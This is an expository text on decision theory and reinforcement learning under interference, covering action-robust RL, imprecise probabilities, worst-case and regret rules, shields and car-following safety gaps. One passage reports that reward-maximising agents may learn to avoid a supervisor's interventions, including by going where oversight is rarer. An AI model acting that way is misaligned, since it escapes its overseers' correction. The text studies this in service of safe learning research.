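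Langlois and Everitt tested the methods in Whisky-Gold, a grid world four squares wide and two high. A bottle of whisky stands on the agent's path to a goal. Moving over it earns a small reward, but for the rest of the attempt a random move replaces the agent's chosen move 90% of the time. The random moves go down or left with probability 0.4 each and up or right with probability 0.1 each, so they tend to take the agent away from the goal. The plots show 15 training runs per method, although an appendix gives the number as 10. All runs of the same method ended with the same behavior.

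| Method | How it values the next state | Drinks the whisky? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | By the best action available there | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | By an action its own policy picks | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | By the action that happens there | No |
| Evolution strategy | It compares the total rewards of whole policies | No |

The agents that drink treat the whisky as a free reward because they value every later square as if they could walk straight from there to the goal. "AI Safety Gridworlds", which introduced Whisky-Gold, suggested a different explanation for an earlier result of this kind: Sarsa learns about the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning learns about the best policy. But Virtual Sarsa still drinks, even though it also learns about the policy it is following.

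The grid has only eight squares and the methods keep a separate entry for each state, so the experiment mainly checks Langlois and Everitt's proofs and is weak evidence about agents that use large neural networks. In other experiments, the methods again differed in how far they adapted to a supervisor's interventions.

Ignoring alterations is sometimes right. If an instructor grabs the wheel whenever a learner drifts toward the edge of the road, the learner should not come to rely on the instructor, who won't be there later. Q-learning suits such cases because it leads to the policy that would be best without the instructor. If the alterations will continue, as in the yard, the agent needs a method that accounts for them.

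Q-learning can account for interference if the agent records each result under the action it chose rather than the one that was executed. Being pushed off the cliff then counts against choosing to step forward, so the agent learns to take the inland path. Schwarz's robot, which learns what usually follows each of its commands, keeps its records this way. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the alteration depends on nothing beyond the current state and what the policy does there. It would not help the worker whose foreman reacts on Monday to her plans for Friday.

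### When the interference depends on the policy

Interference that depends on an agent's policy causes further trouble for these methods. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent made a single choice among three actions, which paid 1, 0 and −1. The interference made an action less likely to be executed the more often the agent's policy chose it. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the action that paid 1, so that action was executed only about 2% of the time and the agent averaged −0.46.

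The evolution strategy learned to choose the worst action 65% of the time, the middle one 33% and the best one 2%. This made the best action the most likely to happen, and the agent averaged 0.55. Always choosing the worst action would have averaged 0.46, so the agent gained by mixing its choices. A fifth method, which adjusts the policy directly in the direction that seems to increase reward, averaged −0.54, worse than the methods that ignored the alteration.

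Empirical Sarsa may have no policy to settle on. Langlois and Everitt give an example with three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 is worth 2 and action 2 is worth −2. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. Somebody replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the agent's policy is to pick action 3 every time. As long as the agent sometimes picks action 1 instead, action 3 is worth more than 2, so the agent should always pick it. But if the agent always picks it, the next choice will be replaced with action 2, which lowers the value of action 3 to −0.8 and makes action 1 look best. A worker would be in this position if her foreman stepped in only when he was certain that she would lift.

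Interference can also stop an agent from collecting the evidence it needs. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that every action happens repeatedly in every state. Agents normally ensure this by sometimes choosing at random. But if the foreman prevents every lift, a worker who chooses Lift at random still learns nothing about what a completed lift is worth.

An agent that takes account of interference can try to avoid it in two ways. It can go where interference is rarer, as a worker does when she moves to a yard the foreman seldom visits, or it can stay where it is and act in a way that doesn't provoke interference. Using causal diagrams, Langlois and Everitt found that reward maximisation gives an agent a reason to do both, while Empirical Sarsa gives it a reason only to go elsewhere.

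Kenton and colleagues later questioned how reliable such diagrams are and listed Langlois and Everitt's paper among the applications in doubt. In their view, the diagrams can be trusted only if the rules governing everything other than the agents' decisions do not depend on one another or on the agents' policies. If we treat the foreman's reactions as part of the worker's surroundings, a foreman who adapts to her habits breaks this condition. The results about which methods ignore interference are more secure, because Langlois and Everitt derived them from the equations without using the diagrams.

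### Planning for a hostile takeover

An agent that has no record of past interference can instead assume some amount of it and plan accordingly. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proposes two models for this, both with an adversary that tries to minimize the agent's total reward.

In the *takeover model*, the adversary's action is executed with probability α at each step, and the agent's action is executed otherwise. In the *shift model*, actions are quantities, such as the force a motor applies, and the adversary can change each one by a limited amount. If the agent picks a and the adversary picks b, the executed action is (1 − α)a + αb. Tessler and colleagues compare a takeover to a sudden push and a shift to a constant force, such as the effect of a robot being heavier than expected.

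The takeover model is a special case of a *robust MDP*, in which the planner knows only a set of possibilities that contains the true next-state probabilities. For example, a car's designer may know only that the car's mass lies within some range. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total under the least favorable possibility in the set. In the takeover model, this set contains every mixture of the agent's policy, with weight 1 − α, and some other policy, with weight α. The designer therefore has to supply only one number, α, but the model covers only disturbances that amount to somebody else choosing one of the agent's available actions.

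Of the three routes to caution, this is the guarded belief. For a fixed α, the agent maximises expected value, but it expects the worst whenever it loses control.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give an equation for the value of a state in the takeover model. With α for the chance of a takeover, it is

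V(s) = (1 − α) max Q(s, a) + α min Q(s, b).

The agent executes the best available action with probability 1 − α and the worst with probability α. Q(s, a) is again the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, so a planner can work backward from the last step.

In a single isolated choice, the possibility of a takeover does not change which action is best. The agent's choice affects the outcome only if there is no takeover, and the probability of that is 1 − α whichever action it chooses. Suppose r is 0.95 in the yard, so that Lift is worth 8.55 and Carry 7.95. A hostile adversary who takes over will make the worker carry. If α is 0.1, choosing Lift is worth 0.9 × 8.55 + 0.1 × 7.95 = 8.49, while choosing Carry is worth 7.95. Lift would still be better if α were 0.9.

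The worker had only one choice to make, but the risk of jostling still changed it, because she could be jostled only if she lifted and could avoid that by carrying. In the takeover model, her choice affects neither her chance of losing control nor the actions available to the adversary.

The possibility of a takeover matters when the agent can influence which state it will be in at the time. The worst available action on the cliff path is stepping off the edge, while the inland path has no edge. Working backward gives the dangerous step a value of 10 − 110α and the inland path a value of 6, so at the fork the agent should choose the cliff only if α is at most 4/110. The adversary may also take over at the fork and choose the worse path. If α is 0.1, this lowers the value of being at the fork from 6 to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 5.3, but it doesn't change which path the agent should prefer.

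A longer stretch of cliff makes the condition much stricter. If the path has ten dangerous steps, the agent gets the payoff of 10 only if it keeps control at all ten. The cliff path is then worth 110(1 − α)¹⁰ − 100, which is at least 6 only if α is below about 0.37% per step, roughly a tenth of the limit for a single step.

Liu and colleagues tested their learning method on a standard problem of this kind. The agent must cross a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along the bottom edge between the start and the goal. Each ordinary move carries a penalty of 1, and a fall carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs just above the cliff for ten squares. If an adversary pushes the agent downward with probability 0.2 at each square, only about 11% of attempts get past all ten without a fall. A route one row higher adds two moves, but the agent then falls only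 if the adversary pushes it twice in succession, which has a probability of 0.04 from any given square.

Liu and colleagues trained their agents with α set at 0.2, then tested them with various rates of takeover. In some tests an adversary always pushed the agent downward, and in others the takeover moves were random. Overall, the agents collected much more reward than agents trained with a similar method that assumed no interference. The test shows that planning for takeovers helps when they occur, in a problem where a small detour removes most of the danger.

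### When an agent should choose at random

An agent in the takeover model never needs to choose at random. At each step, either the agent's action or the adversary's is executed, never a combination of the two. The value of a random choice by the agent is therefore an average of the values of the actions it might pick, and an average can't be higher than the best of them. Tessler and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state.

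In the shift model, the two actions combine, and being predictable can lower an agent's reward. Tessler and colleagues give an example with a single state and a reward of x², where x is the executed action. The agent and the adversary each pick a number from −1 to 1, and the agent wants x to be as far from 0 as possible in either direction. If the agent always picks 1, the adversary picks −1 and the executed action becomes 1 − 2α, so the reward is (1 − 2α)² for any α up to 0.5. Always picking −1 gives the same reward.

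Suppose instead that the agent picks 1 or −1 with equal probability. Any shift that hurts it in one case will help it in the other. The average reward is (1 − α)² + α²b², where b is the adversary's pick. The adversary minimizes this by picking 0, so the agent averages at least (1 − α)². If α is 0.25, that is 0.5625, compared with 0.25 from a predictable choice. If α is 0.5, it is 0.25, compared with 0 from a predictable choice.

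The adversary in this example knows the agent's policy but doesn't see which number it has drawn. If he could see the number before responding, he would pull against it each time, and the agent would be back to (1 − 2α)². Random choice therefore helps against physical interference only when the adversary has to commit to a response before seeing the result. A worker who tosses a coin to decide which way to carry a load can surprise someone who has to position himself in advance, but the toss doesn't help her against someone who can wait until she starts to move and still reach her in time.

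### The price of assuming too much interference

Anyone using these models has to choose α, and can set it too high or too low. In the cliff case with one dangerous step, an agent goes inland if it assumes α is above 3.6% and takes the cliff path if it assumes α is lower. The table shows what each path is worth at different true values of α, and how much an agent loses by taking the wrong one.

| True chance of a takeover | Cliff path | Inland path | Loss from taking the wrong path |
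| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 (going inland) |
| 1% | 8.9 | 6 | 2.9 (going inland) |
| 2% | 7.8 | 6 | 1.8 (going inland) |
| 5% | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 (taking the cliff path) |
| 10% | −1 | 6 | 7 (taking the cliff path) |
| 20% | −12 | 6 | 18 (taking the cliff path) |

An overcautious agent loses at most 4 per trip, far less than an incautious one can lose. Even so, the better path for an agent in doubt depends on how likely the high rates are. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true rate is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average rate is 2.9%, so the cliff path is worth 10 − 110 × 0.029 = 6.81. An agent that plans for the 20% rate to be safe will go inland and give up 0.81 per trip on average, or about 810 over a thousand trips.

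An agent can also be overcautious about what an interferer will do after taking over. Suppose the people who bump into it on the cliff path are careless rather than hostile, so that half of the takeovers send it forward and half send it over the edge. The path is then worth 10 − 55α, and the limit on α doubles to about 7.3%. If the true rate is 5%, the path is worth 7.25. An agent that knows the rate but assumes hostility will value the path at 4.5, go inland and lose 1.25 per trip on average.

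The same problem arises on a smaller scale in the yard. If r is 0.95, Lift is better than Carry when δ is below about 7%. A worker who assumes a 12% chance of a jostle will always carry, whatever she believes about her partner. If nobody jostles her, she loses 0.6 per crate by carrying. If the true chance is 5%, she loses only about 0.17.

In 2019, Tessler and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot against an adversary with α set at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. They then tested it without the adversary, but with body weights it had not met in training. In the takeover model, the robot did best when trained with α between 0.1 and 0.15. It did worse with lower values and also with higher ones, as the calculations above would suggest for too strong an adversary.

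More surprisingly, training against a moderate adversary helped even when nothing disturbed the robots afterward. Under those conditions, robots trained with either model did better than ordinarily trained ones in most of the tasks that Tessler and colleagues tried. The robots were still learning, and the takeovers made them try movements they would otherwise have missed. When Tessler and colleagues kept the takeover model's calculations but removed the actual takeovers from training, most of the gain disappeared. By contrast, an agent that already knows the best policy for undisturbed conditions can't improve on it by preparing for disturbances.

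The takeover model produced worse policies than ordinary training when the task was balancing a pole on a moving cart. α was set to 0.1, a value chosen for its results with the hopping robot. Tessler and colleagues suggest that this value may not have suited the new task, or that the adversary may have been strong enough to stop the agent from ever learning to balance the pole. In either case, a level of caution that works in one task can be excessive in another.

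An overcautious agent may also fail to discover its mistake. If it always goes inland, it learns nothing about how often takeovers happen on the cliff. If it does try the cliff path, it needs many safe trips before it can be confident that the takeover rate is below 4/110, because even at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of making 81 trips without a takeover. Each trip also risks a loss of 100. Watching others use the path gives the same information without the danger, provided that whoever interferes with them would treat the agent in the same way.

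## Ruling out actions by dominance and by sets of probabilities

An agent whose record is too short to show how often others will interfere can still rule out some actions. The oldest test for this needs no probabilities. One action *weakly dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. An action is *admissible*, in the original sense, if no other action weakly dominates it. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) applied the term to whole procedures for gathering data and acting on them, which he compared by their average loss in each state.

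Suppose the worker in the yard could also drag a light load along the ground, which is worth 7 if her partner lifts and 6 if her partner doesn't. Carry is worth 1 more in both cases, so the worker can rule out dragging without estimating how likely her partner is to lift. Dominance rules out neither Lift nor Carry, because Lift is better if the partner lifts and Carry is better if she doesn't.

A lottery over other actions can also dominate an action. Suppose the worker has a third option, Wait, in which she stands by the crate, helps if her partner turns up and otherwise fetches a light load late. Wait yields 8.3 if her partner lifts and 4.3 if her partner doesn't. Neither Lift nor Carry dominates it. But a lottery in which she lifts with probability 0.3 and carries with probability 0.7 does, because it averages 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.3 if her partner lifts and 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 if her partner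 doesn't.

Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, a procedure that is not best under any probabilities is always dominated in this way by another. Wait is one such procedure, because Carry has a higher expected value than Wait whenever r is below 0.9, and Lift has a higher one whenever r is above 0.86.

### Dominance when the choice affects the interference

Comparing actions state by state is safe only if the agent's choice doesn't affect which state comes about. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls this condition act-state independence and assumes it throughout, but it often fails when others can interfere with the agent's actions.

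Suppose the worker has to take a load past the foreman and can either rush or go steadily.

| | The foreman leaves her alone | The foreman stops her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rush** | 9 | 2 |
| **Go steadily** | 8 | 1 |

Rushing gives her 1 more in each column, but despite this apparent dominance it can be the worse choice if it makes the foreman more likely to stop her. Suppose he stops 80% of people who rush and only 10% of those who don't. Rushing then averages 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, and going steadily averages 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3. More generally, if he stops her with probability p when she rushes and q when she doesn't, the averages are 9 − 7p and 8 − 7q, so rushing is better only if p − q is less than 1/7.

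The columns are poorly chosen because whether the foreman stops her depends partly on what she does. Whether he would stop her if she rushed, however, is settled before she acts. If he would stop her only for rushing, she gets 2 by rushing and 8 by going steadily, so rushing does not dominate. When other people can react to an agent, each state therefore has to specify how they would respond to each of its actions.

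### Knowing only a range for r

In the crate example, r is the same whether the worker lifts or carries. Suppose she knows only that r lies between 0.80 and 0.95. Interference can easily produce such a range. If her partner decides to lift 95% of the time, and the foreman stops the partner on anywhere from none to 3/19 of those times, r could be anywhere from 0.95 × 16/19 = 0.80 to 0.95.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a belief of this kind to a committee in which each member holds one exact probability. Philosophers call the set of these probabilities a credal set. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes two people who might report the same range. One is committed to an exact probability but can't say what it is. The other has concluded that the evidence doesn't justify an exact probability, which Levi thinks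 can be perfectly rational. He says that picking a number in such a case would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

The expected value of Lift rises from 7.2 at r = 0.80 to 8.55 at r = 0.95, while that of Carry rises only from 7.8 to 7.95. The expected value of Lift minus that of Carry is 8r − 7, which rises from −0.6 to 0.6 and is zero at r = 7/8, the midpoint of the range.

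### E-admissibility and maximality

Levi calls an action *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. Lift and Carry are both E-admissible, because Lift is best when r is above 7/8 and Carry is best when r is below 7/8.

An action is *maximal* if no single rival has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Levi reports that the statistician Peter Walley, in a 1991 book, counted every maximal action as a legitimate choice. Lift and Carry are both maximal, since each has a higher expected value than the other under some probability in the range.

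The two tests always agree when there are only two options, but can disagree when there are more. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that a maximal action may do at least as well as different rivals under different probabilities, whereas an E-admissible action must do at least as well as all of them under the same one. Wait does better than Lift at r = 0.80 (7.5 against 7.2) and better than Carry at r = 0.95 (8.1 against 7.95), so it is maximal, although it isn't E-admissible.

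Levi argues that maximality is too lenient, using an example with two bets on an event of completely unknown probability. One bet pays $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. The agent can also decline both and get nothing. The expected values of the two bets always add up to $10, so at least one of them is worth $5 or more, and declining is never best. If every payoff from the bets is reduced by $10, declining is best when the event has an even chance, because each bet then has an expected value of −$5. E-admissibility therefore rules out declining in the original version but allows it in the altered one. Maximality allows all three options in both versions, because it compares options only in pairs and no option beats another under every probability.

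Walley noted that the disagreement disappears if the agent may choose any lottery over its options. For example, Wait stops being maximal once the worker may draw lots. Levi replied that such freedom is the exception, and that if it were universal, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. A worker in the yard can usually toss a coin, though, so the dispute matters less there than in theory.

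Troffaes also describes a weaker test, *interval dominance*, which removes an action only if its highest expected value is below another action's lowest. It keeps both Lift and Carry because their ranges of expected value overlap. He compares the tests using six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%.

| Heads pays | Tails pays | E-admissible | Maximal | Survives interval dominance |
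| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2.35 | 2.35 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4.1 | −0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3 | No | No | No |

All six bets are admissible in Wald's sense as long as the agent can't draw lots, so the agent needs to know the range to rule any of them out. Every E-admissible action is maximal, and every maximal action survives interval dominance. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) points out that a program with many options can use interval dominance first to shorten the list. In the yard, however, none of the tests rules out Lift or Carry, and the worker still has to do one or the other.

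### Choosing by the worst case

Wald's own rule was to minimise the largest average loss that any state could produce. Stated in payoffs instead of losses, this is the worst-case rule (maximin). He called it generally reasonable when the states have no probabilities or the agent doesn't know them. Savage (1972) says in *The Foundations of Statistics* that Wald never argued for the rule and said only that it might appeal to some people.

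In the yard, the rule favours Carry by 7 to 0, whatever the worker knows about r. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) analyses a version that uses this knowledge, ranking each action by its lowest expected value over a set of probabilities. That value is 7.8 for Carry and 7.2 for Lift, so this version also favours Carry, but by a much smaller margin.

Each version gives up an axiom of ordinary expected-value theory. Savage objected that Wald's rule, applied to payoffs, violates the *sure-thing principle*, the principle that if two actions have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Suppose a storm might close the yard, and the worker would then get the same payoff whatever she had chosen. If that payoff is 7, the worst case is still 0 for Lift and 7 for Carry, so the rule selects Carry. If the payoff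 is 0, the worst case is 0 for both, so the rule ranks the two equally, even though the storm gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the *independence axiom*, which normally requires the ranking of two actions to stay the same when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportions, with any third action. Their reason comes from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. Many people are indifferent between the colours in each urn, but would rather bet on A than on B. No single probability can explain this, because the chances of red and black in B must add up to 1 and so can't both be below one half.

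The worst-case rule can explain the preference for betting on urn A. If urn B might hold no balls of the chosen colour, a bet on B has a lowest expected value of $0, against $50 for a bet on A. Now suppose that someone tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back in B. She will win with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so under the worst-case rule this mixture is worth $50, while a bet on either colour alone is worth $0. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that if bets on red and black are equally good, a half-and-half mixture of them is no better than a bet on red alone.

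Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third action's payoff is certain, because such an action can't serve as a hedge. They also assume *uncertainty aversion*, which means that a mixture of two equally good actions is at least as good as either. They prove that these two conditions, together with some standard ones, hold exactly when the agent ranks actions by their lowest expected value over some set of probabilities.

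In the yard, the worker gains nothing by hedging between Lift and Carry, because both do worst at r = 0.80. A worker who follows this rule will therefore choose between them as if she believed r to be 0.80, just like the worker with the guarded belief. The two workers can choose differently if a third job is available. Suppose sweeping pays 7.7 if the other worker lifts and 8.7 if not, so that its expected value is 8.7 − r. The worker who believes that r is 0.80 will sweep, because she expects to get 7.9. The worst-case worker will carry, because sweeping is worth only 7.75 at its worst, when r = 0.95.

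### Choosing by the largest regret

Savage preferred to apply Wald's rule to regret, which he called "loss". An action's regret at a given r is the highest expected value available at that r, minus the action's own. The *minimax regret* rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

Lift's largest regret is 7.8 − 7.2 = 0.6, at r = 0.80. Carry's is 8.55 − 7.95 = 0.6, at r = 0.95, so the rule ranks them equally. If the worker may toss a fair coin, her largest regret falls to 0.3, because at each end of the range she has an even chance of picking the better action. The rule also recommends tossing a coin in Savage's simplest illustration, which is whether to accept an even-money bet.

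If the agent may wait but may not use a coin, the rule picks Wait, whose largest regret is 0.45. This is odd, since Wait is not best under any value of r. Levi would exclude it because he requires choices to be E-admissible.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that an option the agent doesn't take can change which of the others the rule prefers. Suppose the yard also has a heavier crate. Trying to lift it pays 10 if the partner helps and −10 otherwise, so its expected value is 6 at r = 0.80 and 9 at r = 0.95. The highest value available at r = 0.95 is now 9 instead of 8.55, which raises Carry's largest regret to 1.05. Lift's stays at 0.6, and the heavier crate's is 1.8. Under the rule, the worker should now lift the original crate, but only because the heavier one, which she won't lift, is available. Savage compared this to a customer who orders duck instead of chicken on learning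 that the butcher also has geese. He accepted that the rule doesn't identify the best action and defended it only as a sometimes useful rule of thumb. The worst-case rule avoids this problem because it scores each action without reference to the others.

### Pessimism and the use of evidence

Two common complaints about Wald's rule are that it is "ultrapessimistic" and that it can ignore even extensive evidence. Savage thought both were justified when the rule was applied to payoffs but not when it was applied to regret. He illustrated the second with an example from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann. Someone watches n tosses of a coin, which may be biased, and then names a number x between 0 and 1. She pays a fine of (1 − x)² if the next toss is heads and x² if it is tails. Always naming 1/2 costs exactly 1/4 whatever the coin's bias. Any procedure that sometimes names another number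 costs more than 1/4 on average if the coin is fair. Wald's rule therefore tells her to name 1/2 even after a thousand heads in a row.

Regret here is the squared distance between x and the true chance of heads, because it leaves out the part of the fine that even someone who knew the coin's bias couldn't avoid. The best procedure by this measure uses the tosses and has an average regret of 1/(4(1 + √n)²), or about 0.002 after 100 tosses. Always naming 1/2 can give a regret of up to 0.25.

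But the regret rule can also give too much weight to an extreme case. Savage describes a problem, due to Herman Rubin, of estimating a coin's chance of heads. With 10,000 tosses, if the coin is exactly fair, the regret rule's estimate has about 2% less average squared error than the proportion of heads. If the true chance is 0.9, the rule's error is about 2.7 times that of the proportion. Hardly anyone would accept that trade-off without a strong reason to think the coin was nearly fair.

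Gilboa and Schmeidler's version can respond to evidence if the agent uses it to narrow the set of probabilities. Their axioms don't specify how to narrow it. One approach is to discard any r that would make the record very surprising. If r were 0.5, a partner would lift on at least 19 of 20 mornings about once in 50,000 times, so the worker can safely discard that value. If r were 0.80, the chance would be about 7%, so she might keep it. A record of 190 lifts in 200 mornings would rule out 7/8 as well, since the chance of at least that many lifts would be less than one in a thousand if r were 7/8. Lift would then be better at every remaining value, so the worst-case rule would also favour it.

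The table shows how the choice between Lift and Carry depends on the range, if the worker can't toss a coin.

| Range of r | E-admissible and maximal | Worst-case expected value | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | Both | Carry | Carry |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | Both | Carry | Carry |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | Both | Carry | Tie |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | Both | Carry | Lift |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | Lift | Lift | Lift |

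Raising the top of the range from 0.95 to 0.99 doesn't affect the worst-case rule, although Lift is then best over about 61% of the range instead of half. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin propose measures of this kind, based on how much of the set makes an action best, in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*. The complaint about evidence is still partly right, because although the worst-case rule uses evidence that moves the lower end of the range, for these two actions it isn't affected by evidence that raises the upper end.

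Levi answers the charge of pessimism by using the worst case only to break ties. The worker first finds the E-admissible actions and then picks the one with the highest worst-case expected value. Levi argues that she has already used everything she believes about r by that stage, so looking at the worst case expresses a further preference for security, not a belief that the worst is likely. In the yard, this procedure leads her to choose Carry. In Levi's original betting example, it leads her to take one of the bets, whereas the plain worst-case rule leads her to decline both.

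*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers a related defence of the worst-case rule. It calls a preference objectively rational if the chosen action does at least as well under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if the action's lowest expected value is at least as high. The worst-case rule never contradicts a unanimous set, so its pessimism matters only when the probabilities disagree about which action is better. This is a fair defence for a single choice, but Walley worried about several choices made separately. Someone offered each of Levi's original bets separately will decline both under the worst-case rule, although taking both would guarantee $10. Levi answered that someone who expects both offers should consider them together.

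The worker expects more crates, so she should consider how today's choice affects what she can learn and do tomorrow. She can still learn about r while carrying, because she can see from across the yard whether her partner is at the crate. If the partner keeps coming, the bottom of the range will eventually pass 7/8 and the worker will start to lift. But the partner gets 0 each morning she is alone at the crate, and she may give up before then.

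## Ruling out actions that others could turn into accidents

Some results are so bad that an agent may want to rule out an action that risks them, whatever its average payoff. A *safety test* admits an action only if the agent will still be able to avoid harm afterward, whatever the others do. The test applies to each action separately, whereas dominance and the tests based on sets of probabilities compare actions with each other.

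Suppose the yard manager counts a lone lift as an accident, because the crate can tip onto the person holding it. Lift then fails the test if anybody could stop the partner, even when r is 0.99. The worker therefore has to carry, as she did under the ban on two-person lifts.

### Finding the safe states

An agent that avoids harm on its next move may still be heading for it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when there are limits on what an agent can do, a harmless state may be one from which every available action eventually leads to a violation. A car travelling at 20 m/s ten metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 25 metres to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s². The test therefore needs the set of states from which the agent can stay out of harm indefinitely. A simple procedure finds it:

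1. Start with all the harmless states.
2. Delete any state in which, whatever the agent does, some move by the others could take it out of the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to delete.
4. In each remaining state, admit only the actions that keep the agent in the set whatever the others do.

Suppose a worker is on a loading platform six squares deep, with square 1 next to the edge and a wall behind square 6. Each turn she can stay or move one square, and then someone may push her toward the edge. Squares 1 to 3 are icy, so a push there moves her two squares, while a push on the dry squares, 4 to 6, moves her one.

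The first round deletes square 1, because the farthest she can get from the edge in one step is square 2, and a push from there sends her over. Square 2 stays in the set this round, because she can step to square 3 and a push from there only takes her back to square 1, which was in the set when the round began. The second round deletes square 2 because square 1 is no longer in the set. The third round deletes nothing.

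| Square | Result | Moves admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Deleted in round one | None |
| 2 | Deleted in round two | None |
| 3 | Safe | Step away from the edge |
| 4 | Safe | Stay, or step away |
| 5 | Safe | Any |
| 6 | Safe | Stay, or step toward the edge |

Control engineers call the remaining set the maximal controlled invariant set, and computer scientists call it the winning region of a safety game. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) explains that the two are the same. A program that applies the test to another program's choices is called a *shield*. The shield in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) passes on a proposed action if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one.

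According to *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), the test bars an action exactly when allowing it would make it impossible to guarantee safety. The test needs no record of how the agent reached its present state, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the computing time as proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. But the number of states grows quickly with the number of people. On a platform of 36 squares, two people can be in 1,296 combinations of positions, and six people in more than two billion.

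### Who moves last

The safe set can depend on who has to commit first. Suppose the worker meets another person head-on in a passage just wide enough for two, and each must choose a side. If the worker has to choose first, the other person can see which side she takes and step into her path, so neither side is safe and the procedure deletes the state from the set. If he has to choose first, she can always take the other side, so the state stays in the set.

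In the safety games of *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), the second player sees the first player's move before replying, and uses a strategy that keeps the game safe. A safe set computed in this order would be too large for an agent that has to commit first. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) gives the disturbance any advantage from seeing the other player's action, so that any error makes the estimated safe set too small.

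*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains why giving others the last move makes sense even for a disturbance that doesn't react at all. One of the things that might happen will be the worst for the action the agent chose, so the rule doesn't depend on others having impossibly fast reactions. Somebody looking at his phone as he walks down the passage may step to the worker's side by chance, and a guarantee has to cover that too.

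### How far to stay behind another car

On a real road, other drivers can turn any action into an accident. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway can be surrounded by other cars, and it can't stop all of them from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, note that a car forbidden to get into such positions would have to stay in the parking lot. They also reject test driving alone as proof of safety, because showing that a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

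Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead limits what the agent has to expect from others. It draws on the legal duty of care, under which a driver has to allow for other people's reasonable mistakes but not for everything they could physically do. On a single-lane road, the main rule is to keep enough distance to avoid hitting the car in front if it suddenly brakes. The minimum gap is

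d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear driver's delay before braking, a is the most the rear car might accelerate during the delay, b is the least it will brake afterward, and B is the most the front car might brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². During the delay, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.125 metres to stop, for a total of 65.375 metres. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 65.375 − 25 = 40.375 metres.

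Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters.

| Change | Minimum gap (metres) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40.4 |
| The rear car brakes at 8 or more | 12.8 |
| The rear car has no delay | 25.0 |
| The front car may brake at up to 10 | 45.4 |
| The front car may stop dead | 65.4 |

If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make a *proper response*. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the delay, and then must brake at *b* or more until the gap is big enough again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not start again while the gap is too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. The cars must get too close before they can collide, and when the gap first becomes too small, the rear car still has just enough room to respond. The rule serves the same purpose as the deletion procedure,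 but uses a formula instead of a list of states.

The proof assumes that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than B. If the rear driver keeps a gap of 40.375 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s in the worst case the rule allows for. If the rear car holds its speed during the delay instead of accelerating, it stops with less than 40 centimetres to spare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, since a higher B protects against more behavior but slows traffic. With cars five metres long, a lane moving at 20 m/s can carry about 1,590 cars an hour at the minimum gap of 40.4 metres, but only about 1,020 if every driver has to assume that the car in front may stop dead.

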